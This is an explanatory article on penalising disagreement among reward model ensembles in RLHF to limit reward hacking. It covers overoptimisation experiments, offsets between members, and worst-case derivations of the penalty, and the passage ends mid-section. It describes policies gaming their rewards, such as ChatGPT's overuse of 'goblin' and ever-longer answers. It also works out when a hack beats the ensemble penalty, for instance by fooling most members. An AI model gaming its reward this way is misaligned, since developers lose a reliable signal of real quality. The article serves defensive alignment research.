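# Penalising reward model disagreement in RLHF: the mean-minus-standard-deviation reward and its limits

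## Reward models, reward hacking and the idea of an ensemble

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Having people judge every response produced during training would cost far too much, so developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model, called the policy, to score well on the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, however, and a policy trained hard enough against it learns to produce responses that it scores too highly. One defence is to penalise disagreement between reward models. Developers train several for the same task, average their scores for each response and subtract an amount that grows with the spread of those scores.

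### From preferences to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person or an AI judge preferred. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. They asked people to compare one- to two-second video clips because in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores.

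A reward model for text is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer, which gives a single number r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the labels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

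Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. A pair's loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the preferred response three points above the other, and about 3.05 when it scores it three points below.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted probability. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still give the same response quite different scores, which complicates combining them.

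### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps only the one with the highest reward.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for language models typically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

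average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

KL divergence can also be measured for best-of-n sampling, where it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when choosing among 1,000 responses, and only about 10 when choosing among 60,000. Reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence for a comparable gain in reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, though it is useful for comparisons within either one.

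### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of giving better responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild but well-documented case. ChatGPT used to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without those words. The policy learned to use these words, and the pattern spread to responses written without the Nerdy personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The reward had unintentionally favoured creature metaphors as well as playfulness, and creature metaphors are easier to produce.

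This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens. Early in training, the score and real quality rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards out-of-distribution responses, kinds that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features come to dominate their scores.

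Measuring the effect requires knowing the true reward, which the reward model only approximates, and collecting enough human labels to estimate it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

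The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. This pattern is overoptimisation, the measurable form of reward hacking. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. In the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. The fall was more gradual with larger reward models and more preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

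Independent, well-behaved random noise in the reward model's scores could slow the rise of the gold score, but it would not make the gold score fall. If each score were the true reward plus such noise, choosing the highest-scoring responses would partly mean choosing those whose noise happened to be high. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, a response that scored two points above average would on average be only one point better, but more optimisation would never make things worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the decline, and they mainly suspect failures on out-of-distribution responses. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will go on lengthening its answers past the point where length helps, as they had seen in other experiments.

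The gold reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, so the design captures the gap between a proxy and its labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that correlation between reward models might prevent the results from carrying over to human feedback. The same rise and fall has appeared in other settings, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites 2024 work that found it in direct policy optimisation, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

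The KL penalty is the standard remedy, but it helped little in these experiments. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. The penalty is also limited in principle, because it discourages any departure from the starting model, including the real improvements a developer wants as well as the hacks. Fresh human labels on the policy's current responses are a more direct remedy, since they correct the reward model on the kind of responses the policy now produces, but each new round of labels costs money.

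### Disagreement as a warning

A better-targeted penalty would apply only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. A single reward model gives little help in finding those cases, because it returns just one number for any response, familiar or bizarre. An ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task, returns several numbers for each response, and the spread between them can help identify where the reward is unreliable.

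The reasoning assumes that different members make different errors. Suppose five members each wrongly give a high score to one in ten responses of some unfamiliar kind, independently of the others. When one member overrates a response, the chance that the other four all do so as well is one in 10,000, so an overrated response will almost always produce disagreement. The calculation assumes this independence but doesn't establish it. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which one member scored an off-topic reply well and the ensemble as a whole corrected the error, and another in which every member gave a high score to a wordy, unhelpful reply.

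Averaging the reward models' scores does not penalise disagreement between them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) notes that if one member overestimates a response while the rest are accurate, the mean still rises, and the policy can still exploit the faulty member. Subtracting a measure of the scores' spread offsets some or all of that rise.

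The spread should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more labels. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real differences of opinion in the labels, and more labels of the same kind would not remove it. Preference data contains plenty of aleatoric uncertainty. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%.

An ensemble can distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by how much its members' predictions differ. For example, the members' average prediction might be that people prefer the first of two responses with probability 0.5. If every member predicts 0.5, the uncertainty is wholly aleatoric, because the members all predict that people are split. If half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the members' predictions conflict, and most of the uncertainty is epistemic. The variance of the label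 is 0.25 in both cases. It is the sum of the variance of the members' predictions (0 in the first case, 0.16 in the second) and the average variance that remains within each member's prediction (0.25 and 0.09).

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward model uncertainty, states the assumption behind most uses of this idea. Each response has one fixed true reward, and all the randomness is in the labels people give when they compare two responses. Under that assumption, uncertainty about the reward itself is purely epistemic. Other researchers let the reward vary too, so it can also have aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has separate terms for disagreement within an ensemble of models and disagreement among three simulated annotators, and discounts the reward for both. The choice matters in practice because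 disagreement among readers does not by itself make a response a hack.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of combining several rewards to make hacking harder predates its use in language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, suggested taking the average, the minimum or a quantile of several reward functions. It added that some bad behaviours might affect all of them "in a correlated manner".

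A year later Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward predictors, each on a random resample of the human comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also sent the pairs of clips on which the predictions varied most to a human for labelling, which is nearly the opposite of penalising disagreement. Disagreement was a crude signal for choosing pairs, and on some tasks using it made the results worse.

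The penalty's closest precursor is in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything out. The danger there is much the same, because a model learned from the recordings is unreliable outside them, and an agent that plans with it will find and exploit its errors. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assuming worse outcomes where knowledge is lacking. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) subtracted from the reward a coefficient times an estimate of the error in their model of the environment. They proved that if the estimate is never smaller than the actual error, and the coefficient is suitably chosen, the agent's real return is at least as high as its penalised return.

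The proof depends on having such an estimate, and Yu and colleagues did not claim to have one. Each member of their ensemble predicted both an outcome and a margin of error for that prediction, and they used the largest of these margins rather than the spread between members. In the same month, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the later practice with language models. It used disagreement between members to mark situations as unknown, and gave a large negative reward for entering them.

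When pessimism is applied to language models, the uncertain quantity becomes the reward, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. An offline agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, whereas a language model's action just adds the next piece of text to the existing text.

Two papers in late 2023 used ensembles of reward models to reduce overoptimisation in RLHF. Coste and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first study of this approach for language models, reused the gold reward model design with open models: a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. They penalised the variance of the members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preference data and reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and one of their ways of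 combining scores was the mean minus the standard deviation. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported negative results with reward ensembles in 2022, and suspected that the members were too alike because all of them were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

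## How the mean-minus-standard-deviation reward is computed

The penalised reward for a response is the mean of the members' scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation. If an ensemble of M reward models gives a response the scores r₁, …, r_M, then

penalised reward = μ − kσ, where μ = (1/M) Σ rᵢ and σ² = (1/M) Σ (rᵢ − μ)²

The developer chooses the coefficient k, the number of points a response loses for each point of standard deviation. Setting k to zero leaves the plain mean.

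### From the members' scores to the reward

Each member scores the response separately, and the developer puts the scores on a common scale before applying the formula. Suppose five members give one response scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.8, and another response 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3. The first has the higher mean, 1.4 against 1.2, but only because one member scored it 2.8. Its standard deviation is 0.71, against 0.06 for the second. With k = 1, the penalised rewards are 0.69 and 1.14, so the second response gets the higher reward.

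In best-of-n sampling and PPO alike, this number replaces the score of a single reward model. In PPO the KL penalty still applies, so a response y to a prompt x earns

μ − kσ − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting model. The two penalties respond to different things. The KL term depends only on how far the policy has changed the probability of the response, and it becomes a bonus when the policy now gives the response a lower probability than the starting model did. As Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, point out, PPO can still sample a poor response of this kind, and the KL term then does nothing to discourage it. The disagreement penalty depends only on the members' scores.

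The members' weights stay fixed while the policy trains, but all M models have to be in memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this memory requirement as a reason to look for a measure of uncertainty that needs less memory.

Papers also differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Coste and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues divide the squared deviations by M, as above, while *RewardUQ* and Hahami and colleagues divide by M − 1. With five ensemble members, dividing by M − 1 makes the standard deviation 12% larger, which has the same effect as raising k from 1 to 1.12.

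### Offsets that look like disagreement

The common scale matters because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the absolute level of a member's scores. A constant C(x) can be added to all of a member's scores for a prompt x without changing the preferences it predicts, and this constant can differ between members and between prompts. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 5 and 4. Both predict a 73% probability that people prefer the first response, yet the standard deviation for each response is 1.5.

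Offsets alone would do little harm, since every response to the prompt would lose the same amount and the ranking would not change. They can do harm when members also make real errors. Suppose five members agree about a prompt except for offsets of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With k = 1, an ordinary response, worth 0 apart from the offsets, gets a penalised reward of −1.41. If a hack adds one point to the score of the member with the lowest offset, that score moves towards the others, the standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1.17, and the penalised reward rises by 0.45. Without the offsets, the same hack would lower the penalised reward by 0.20.

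The mean avoids this problem because the offsets average out to a single constant for the prompt. But the lowest score in the example always comes from the member with the offset of −2, so an ensemble that uses the minimum behaves like a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and minimum "meaningless" when the members' offsets differ.

Christiano and colleagues normalised each ensemble member's output separately, which removes one constant per member and any difference in scale. This suits a task with no prompts, but a language reward model's offsets vary from prompt to prompt, so this normalisation does not remove them.

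The remedy of Eisenstein and colleagues acts during training. They add a term to the loss for each preference pair, which becomes

−log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where η is a small positive number. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the first term unchanged, while the second is smallest when the scores sum to zero. In the two-member example, the scores of 2 and 1 become 0.5 and −0.5, and so do the scores of 5 and 4. The false disagreement disappears and both members still predict 73%. The members do have to carry this convention over to prompts outside the training data. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not need the extra term, because their labels already fix the level of the score.

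*RewardUQ* calls this centring a crucial step that people often overlook and warns that without it the ensemble can show "unintended large standard deviations". Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a widely used training library, listed the centring term as an option in April 2025, with a recommended η of 0.01, but it was off by default.

Subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt also cancels the offset C(x) exactly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did this for a different purpose, before applying a non-linear function to the reward. For harmlessness, their reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the 85th percentile of the scores. In an ensemble, however, any real disagreement about the reference carries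 over into the score of every other response.

Differences in scale need a separate correction. If one member's scores are always twice another's, the two rank all responses identically, but the gap between them grows with the score, so the penalty is largest for the responses that both rate best. Dividing each member's centred scores by their standard deviation over a shared set of responses corrects this. Zhai and colleagues also mention differences in scale, but they instead subtract the average standard deviation of all responses seen so far from each response's own. That keeps the typical penalty near zero, but it shifts every response's reward by about the same amount, so it corrects neither scale differences nor offsets for particular responses.

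### How many members a hack has to fool

Once the scores are comparable, a simple case shows what the penalty can do. Suppose five members agree about an ordinary response and score it 0. A hack adds one point to the score of each member that it fools and nothing to the others. With k = 1, the penalised reward depends on how many it fools:

| Members fooled | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised reward |
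|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.49 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

The mean alone would reward the policy for fooling even one ensemble member. With the penalty, the hack scores lower than the ordinary response until it fools three members. When it fools all five, their scores no longer disagree, so the penalty is zero and the hack receives the full point.

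The general rule follows from the formulas for the mean and standard deviation of a two-valued quantity. If the hack fools a share f of the members and adds h points to each of their scores, the mean rises by fh and the standard deviation becomes h√(f(1 − f)). The hack pays when

fh > kh√(f(1 − f))

Dividing by h and squaring gives f² > k²f(1 − f), and hence

f > k² / (1 + k²)

The threshold does not depend on h, the size of the error. With k = 1 a hack must fool more than half of the members, and with k = 2 more than 80%. At k = 0.5 the threshold is 20%, so fooling exactly one member of five produces no net gain. Raising k moves the threshold towards 100% without reaching it, but also increases the penalty on every good response that the members disagree about.

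The threshold assumes that the members agreed before the hack. If they already disagreed, the result depends on which members' scores the hack inflates, as it did with the offsets.

### When a higher score lowers the reward

Differentiation shows how much each member's score contributes. Raising member j's score rⱼ by a small amount raises the mean by 1/M of that amount. For the standard deviation, differentiating σ² gives 2σ · ∂σ/∂rⱼ = (2/M)(rⱼ − μ), so ∂σ/∂rⱼ = (rⱼ − μ)/(Mσ). Together,

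∂(μ − kσ)/∂rⱼ = (1/M) [1 − k(rⱼ − μ)/σ]

The bracket is negative when rⱼ is more than 1/k standard deviations above the mean, or one standard deviation when k = 1. Beyond that point, raising the member's score lowers the penalised reward, because it adds more to the penalty than to the mean. None of M scores can be more than √(M − 1) standard deviations above their mean, and for five members this limit is 2. Raising one of the five scores therefore never lowers the penalised reward when k is 0.5 or less.

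The effect is reversed for members below the mean. With k = 1, raising the score of a member one standard deviation below the mean adds twice as much to the reward as it would under plain averaging. The policy therefore gains most from responses that raise the lowest scores, either because the responses are better or because they exploit the low-scoring members' errors as well as the others'.

The penalised reward can also fall below every member's score. If the scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2.2, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the reward with k = 1 is 1.8. A response that all five members score at 2 gets a higher reward, 2.0, even though four members rate the two responses equally and the fifth rates this one lower. This is the intended result if the score of 3 is an error. But if it reflects a real strength that the other scores miss, the penalty subtracts more than the high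 score added to the mean.

### Other ways to combine the scores

Three other rules appear often in this literature. The median takes the middle score. The worst-case reward takes the lowest. The variance-penalised reward subtracts λσ² in place of kσ, where λ is its own coefficient. In the same example, with h = 1, k = 1 and λ = 1, they give:

| Members fooled | Mean | Median | Worst-case | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus variance |
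|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median protects against a hack only if fewer than half of the ensemble's members overrate it. The worst-case reward, which is the lowest score from any member, protects against the hack as long as at least one member does not overrate it. Coste and colleagues also list its lack of a coefficient to tune as an advantage. But if one member wrongly gives a good response a low score, that score becomes the reward. Neither rule gives the hack a lower reward than the ordinary response when only some members overrate it, so training does not steer the policy away from a hack that one member overrates.

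Under the variance penalty, whether a hack pays depends on the size of the error. It adds fh to the mean and h²f(1 − f) to the variance, so it pays when

f > 1 − 1/(λh)

With a variance penalty and λ = 1, a hack that fools one member of five raises the penalised reward as long as the error is smaller than 1.25 points. An error of 10 points raises it only if the hack fools more than 90% of the members. The penalty is therefore small for small disagreements and disproportionately large for large ones. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 with PPO. At those values, the limit for fooling one member of five rises to 2.5 and 12.5 points.

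The rules also differ in how they respond to rescaled scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean, the median, the lowest score and the mean minus k standard deviations, so each of these rules still ranks the responses the same way. (In PPO, the developer would also have to double β to keep the same balance with the KL penalty.) The variance quadruples, so a rule that subtracts λ times the variance needs λ halved to preserve the ranking. A λ tuned for one ensemble may be far too strong or too weak for another with larger or smaller scores, whereas k needs no adjustment for scale.

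In practice, penalising the standard deviation and penalising the variance can work about equally well. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, compared the two in best-of-n sampling, using a 70-million-parameter reward model that gives a mean and a variance for each response. The variance penalty may have performed slightly better.

### Deriving the penalty from a worst case

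Researchers mostly chose these rules because they were simple and seemed to work. Hahami and colleagues (2026) show that several of them follow from one principle. They treat the reward for a response as a random quantity with a distribution P, which the members' scores can represent. They then imagine an adversary who replaces P with another distribution Q in order to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays b points for each nat of KL divergence between Q and P. The effective reward is the outcome of the adversary's best choice:

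min over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q ‖ P) }

The adversary does best by shifting probability towards low rewards, making Q(r) proportional to P(r)exp(−r/b). To find the effective reward, let Z = E_P[exp(−r/b)] be the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Then log(Q/P) = −r/b − log Z, and the adversary's payment is −E_Q[r] − b log Z. Adding the expected reward E_Q[r] cancels the first term, which leaves

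effective reward = −b log E_P[exp(−r/b)]

When b is very large, the adversary can hardly afford to change anything, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, changes become almost free, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the worst-case reward. Between the two extremes, it expands into a series that begins

μ − σ²/(2b) + κ₃/(6b²) − …

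where κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the second is zero. The effective reward is then exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is the variance-penalised reward with λ = 1/(2b).

The derivation supports a variance penalty rather than a standard deviation penalty because the adversary is penalised for lowering the reward, not held to a fixed limit. Lowering the mean of a Gaussian by a points incurs a penalty of b·a²/(2σ²). The adversary's best choice is a = σ²/b, which lowers the reward by σ²/(2b), net of the penalty. A wider distribution makes the penalty for a given reduction smaller, so the adversary lowers the mean further and the net reduction grows with the square of σ. To obtain kσ instead, b would have to equal σ/(2k), so that the penalty coefficient rose with the members' disagreement.

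A standard deviation penalty does follow if the adversary has a fixed budget of δ nats. For a Gaussian, the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the worst distribution within this budget is the same Gaussian with its mean shifted. The budget allows a shift of σ√(2δ), so the effective reward is μ − kσ with k = √(2δ), and k = 1 corresponds to half a nat. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026), citing earlier work by Lam, states that the formula holds approximately for other distributions when the budget is small. *RewardUQ* interprets the penalized reward more simply, as the lower end of a confidence interval. If the true reward had a Gaussian distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, it would exceed μ − σ with probability 84%. Hahami and colleagues' argument for using the variance therefore doesn't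 rule out the standard deviation.

When a hack fools one member of five, the exact effective reward with b = 0.25 is 0.05, whereas the mean minus the variance term is −0.12. The exact formula only reweights the members' scores, so its result never falls below the lowest score and never falls when a member's score rises. Fooling a single member therefore always raises the policy's reward a little. A reward below every member's score, such as −0.12 or the −0.20 from the standard deviation penalty, makes sense only if the true reward may lie outside the range of those scores. That is reasonable to believe with only five members, but it is an extra assumption.

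For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, which would leave no new coefficient to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles. The rule can give extreme values of λ. For example, Coste and colleagues trained with β = 0.01, for which the rule gives λ = 50, or 500 times the 0.1 they used. Hahami and colleagues propose that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for ensemble members whose spread does not match the real uncertainty, but they ran no training experiments to test this.

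The penalty for uncertainty comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, not from the mathematics alone. The same paper derives a second formula, b log E_P[exp(r/b)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, and in that formula uncertainty raises the reward.

### The error in a standard deviation from five scores

All these formulas treat the mean and variance as known, but an ensemble gives only a few scores from which to estimate them. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from M scores as √(2/(M − 1)), assuming the scores are independent draws from a Gaussian. This is about 71% for five members, the number that both Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues normally used. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. Taking the square root to get the standard deviation roughly halves the relative error, to about 35% for five members.

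Hahami and colleagues still recommend the mean minus the variance term for small ensembles, because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate from so few scores. Applying the exact formula directly to the members' scores gives a reward that is too high on average and, when b is small, depends heavily on any one low score.

Scoring the response again does not reduce the error in the estimated standard deviation, because the same five members return the same five scores. Optimisation can make the error worse by selecting responses on which the members agree by chance. If the members' scores for a response were independent Gaussian draws, the estimated standard deviation (dividing by M − 1) would be less than half its true value about 9% of the time. Among 1,000 such responses to a prompt, roughly 90 would then receive less than half the penalty they should, and best-of-n sampling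 would favour them.

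## Why reward models disagree about unfamiliar responses

The penalty helps only if the members' scores spread out on the responses that the reward gets wrong. Training does not optimise for this. Every member minimises the same kind of loss on much the same preference pairs, and the members disagree on other responses because those pairs don't fully determine how to score them.

### Many scoring functions fit the same data

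A reward model has far more weights than a preference dataset can determine. Many settings of those weights fit the data and predict held-out preferences about equally well, but give different scores to responses unlike any in the data. Researchers call this underspecification.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found evidence of underspecification in every application it examined. Predictors that did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution behaved differently from one another under stress tests, depending on choices as arbitrary as the random seed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that give different out-of-distribution predictions.

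When reward models start from the same language model, random differences between them come mainly from the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training pairs. Even a little randomness is enough to make the models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten separate output layers on one shared copy of Gemma-2B-IT, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained them on the same preference labels. Although each layer had only about 2,000 trainable weights, they disagreed about responses in all four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

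### An example with two features

Suppose a member's score is a × length + b × emoji, where each feature is zero for a typical response. In the preference data, the two responses in a pair often differ in length, but no response contains any emoji. For one pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to b is

−(1 − p)(e⁺ − e⁻)

where p is the probability that the member gives to the actual label, and e⁺ and e⁻ are the amounts of emoji in the preferred response and the other one. The second bracket is zero for every pair, so training never changes b. Each of five members keeps the value it started with, say 1, −1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

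Length is different. If people in the data tended to prefer the somewhat longer response, the same evidence pushes every member's a towards the same value, and the five slopes might end up at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. For a response 10 units from typical along one feature, the results with k = 1 are:

| Feature | Members' slopes | Mean score | Standard deviation | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
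| Emoji | 1, −1, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Length | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 10 | 0.63 | 9.4 |

Each unit of emoji adds nothing to the mean and 0.71 to the standard deviation, so the penalised reward falls as the policy adds emoji. Each unit of length adds 1 to the mean and only 0.063 to the standard deviation, so the penalised reward keeps rising with length unless k exceeds about 16. A k that large would heavily penalise ordinary disagreement about good responses.

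The members agree about length because the data determined the slope, but only over the lengths it contained. If extra length stops helping after 3 units, all five members overrate a 10-unit response by about 7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.63. Disagreement grows with distance, but only in proportion to the mean, so it remains a small fraction of it.

A response with an unfamiliar feature can still get a positive penalised reward if it also has a rewarded feature. A response with one extra unit each of length and emoji gets scores of 1.9, 0, 1.6, 0.5 and 1.0, for a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.70 and a penalised reward of 0.30. The extra length alone would get a penalised reward of 0.94, so training favours dropping the emoji, but the response with both still beats the typical one.

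The disagreement about emoji depends on the members keeping their random slopes. Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights towards zero, would shrink all five slopes and the disagreement with them, even though the data would contain no new information about emoji. One type of ensemble in *RewardUQ* avoids this by pulling each member's weights towards its random starting values instead.

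### Uncertainty from the comparisons themselves

For a linear model, a developer can calculate the uncertainty without training several members. *RewardUQ* describes a reward model whose score is θ'z. Here z is the embedding, the list of numbers that the language model computes for a prompt and response just before the output layer, θ is the list of output weights, and the prime marks a transpose. Before any data, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Preference pairs narrow this distribution, and fitting a Gaussian around its peak gives the uncertainty of a score as

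u = √(z'H⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)' + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. H measures how much the paired responses differed in each direction, and its inverse makes the uncertainty small in directions with many large differences. The full formula also gives more weight to pairs for which the model's prediction is close to 50%. *RewardUQ* omits these weights to save computation.

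Suppose λ = 1 and 250 pairs each differ by one unit of length and not at all in emoji. The diagonal entries of H are then 251 for length and 1 for emoji, so the uncertainty is 1/√251, or 0.063, per unit of length and 1 per unit of emoji. The five-member ensemble has the same uncertainty for length. Its uncertainty for emoji is 0.71, which is roughly what five random draws from this prior would give.

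H contains only the differences between the two responses in each pair, so a feature can be common in the comparison data and still count as unfamiliar. If the feature is always the same in both responses, the uncertainty about it stays as high as if it had never occurred. Features of the prompt are an extreme case, since both responses share them, and uncertainty about them produces the offsets between members.

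The formula misses two kinds of error. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of z, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the benefit of length might level off. It also treats z as fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues object that analytic estimates cover the uncertainty from having finitely many preference pairs, but not from the features that pretraining produced. A language model from another pretraining run might represent the same response differently and lead to a different score.

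### From linear models to neural networks

Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, but very wide ones have a similar split between what the data determine and what chance leaves behind. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the output of such a network, fully trained with a squared-error loss, as μ(x) + γ(x). The first part depends on the training data and the architecture, so it is the same for every member. The second is

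γ(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)

where f₀ is the random function that the network computed before training, X is the set of training inputs, and Θ measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. The subtracted term is a prediction of f₀(x) from the values of f₀ on the training inputs. At a training input this prediction is exact, γ is zero and the members agree. Where the training inputs are a poor guide to x, much of the random starting function survives, as the emoji slopes did.

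Real reward models differ from this theory in their loss and finite width, but the most important difference is that only their output layer is randomly initialised. If the same logic holds, ensemble members that share a pretrained model also share most of their starting function, so their predictions should differ less.

The spread of an ordinary ensemble also differs from the uncertainty that Bayesian inference would give. In the wide-network theory, the random starting function varies too little to match a Bayesian posterior, because the hidden-layer weights do not contribute to its variance as they should. Adding a random, untrainable function to each member supplies the missing variance, and He and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions are more conservative. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also found that ensemble variance can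 differ significantly from Bayesian uncertainty in models that combine many random features. The two agreed if the features were Gaussian, which real features need not be.

### How much real reward models disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments to separate the randomness of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

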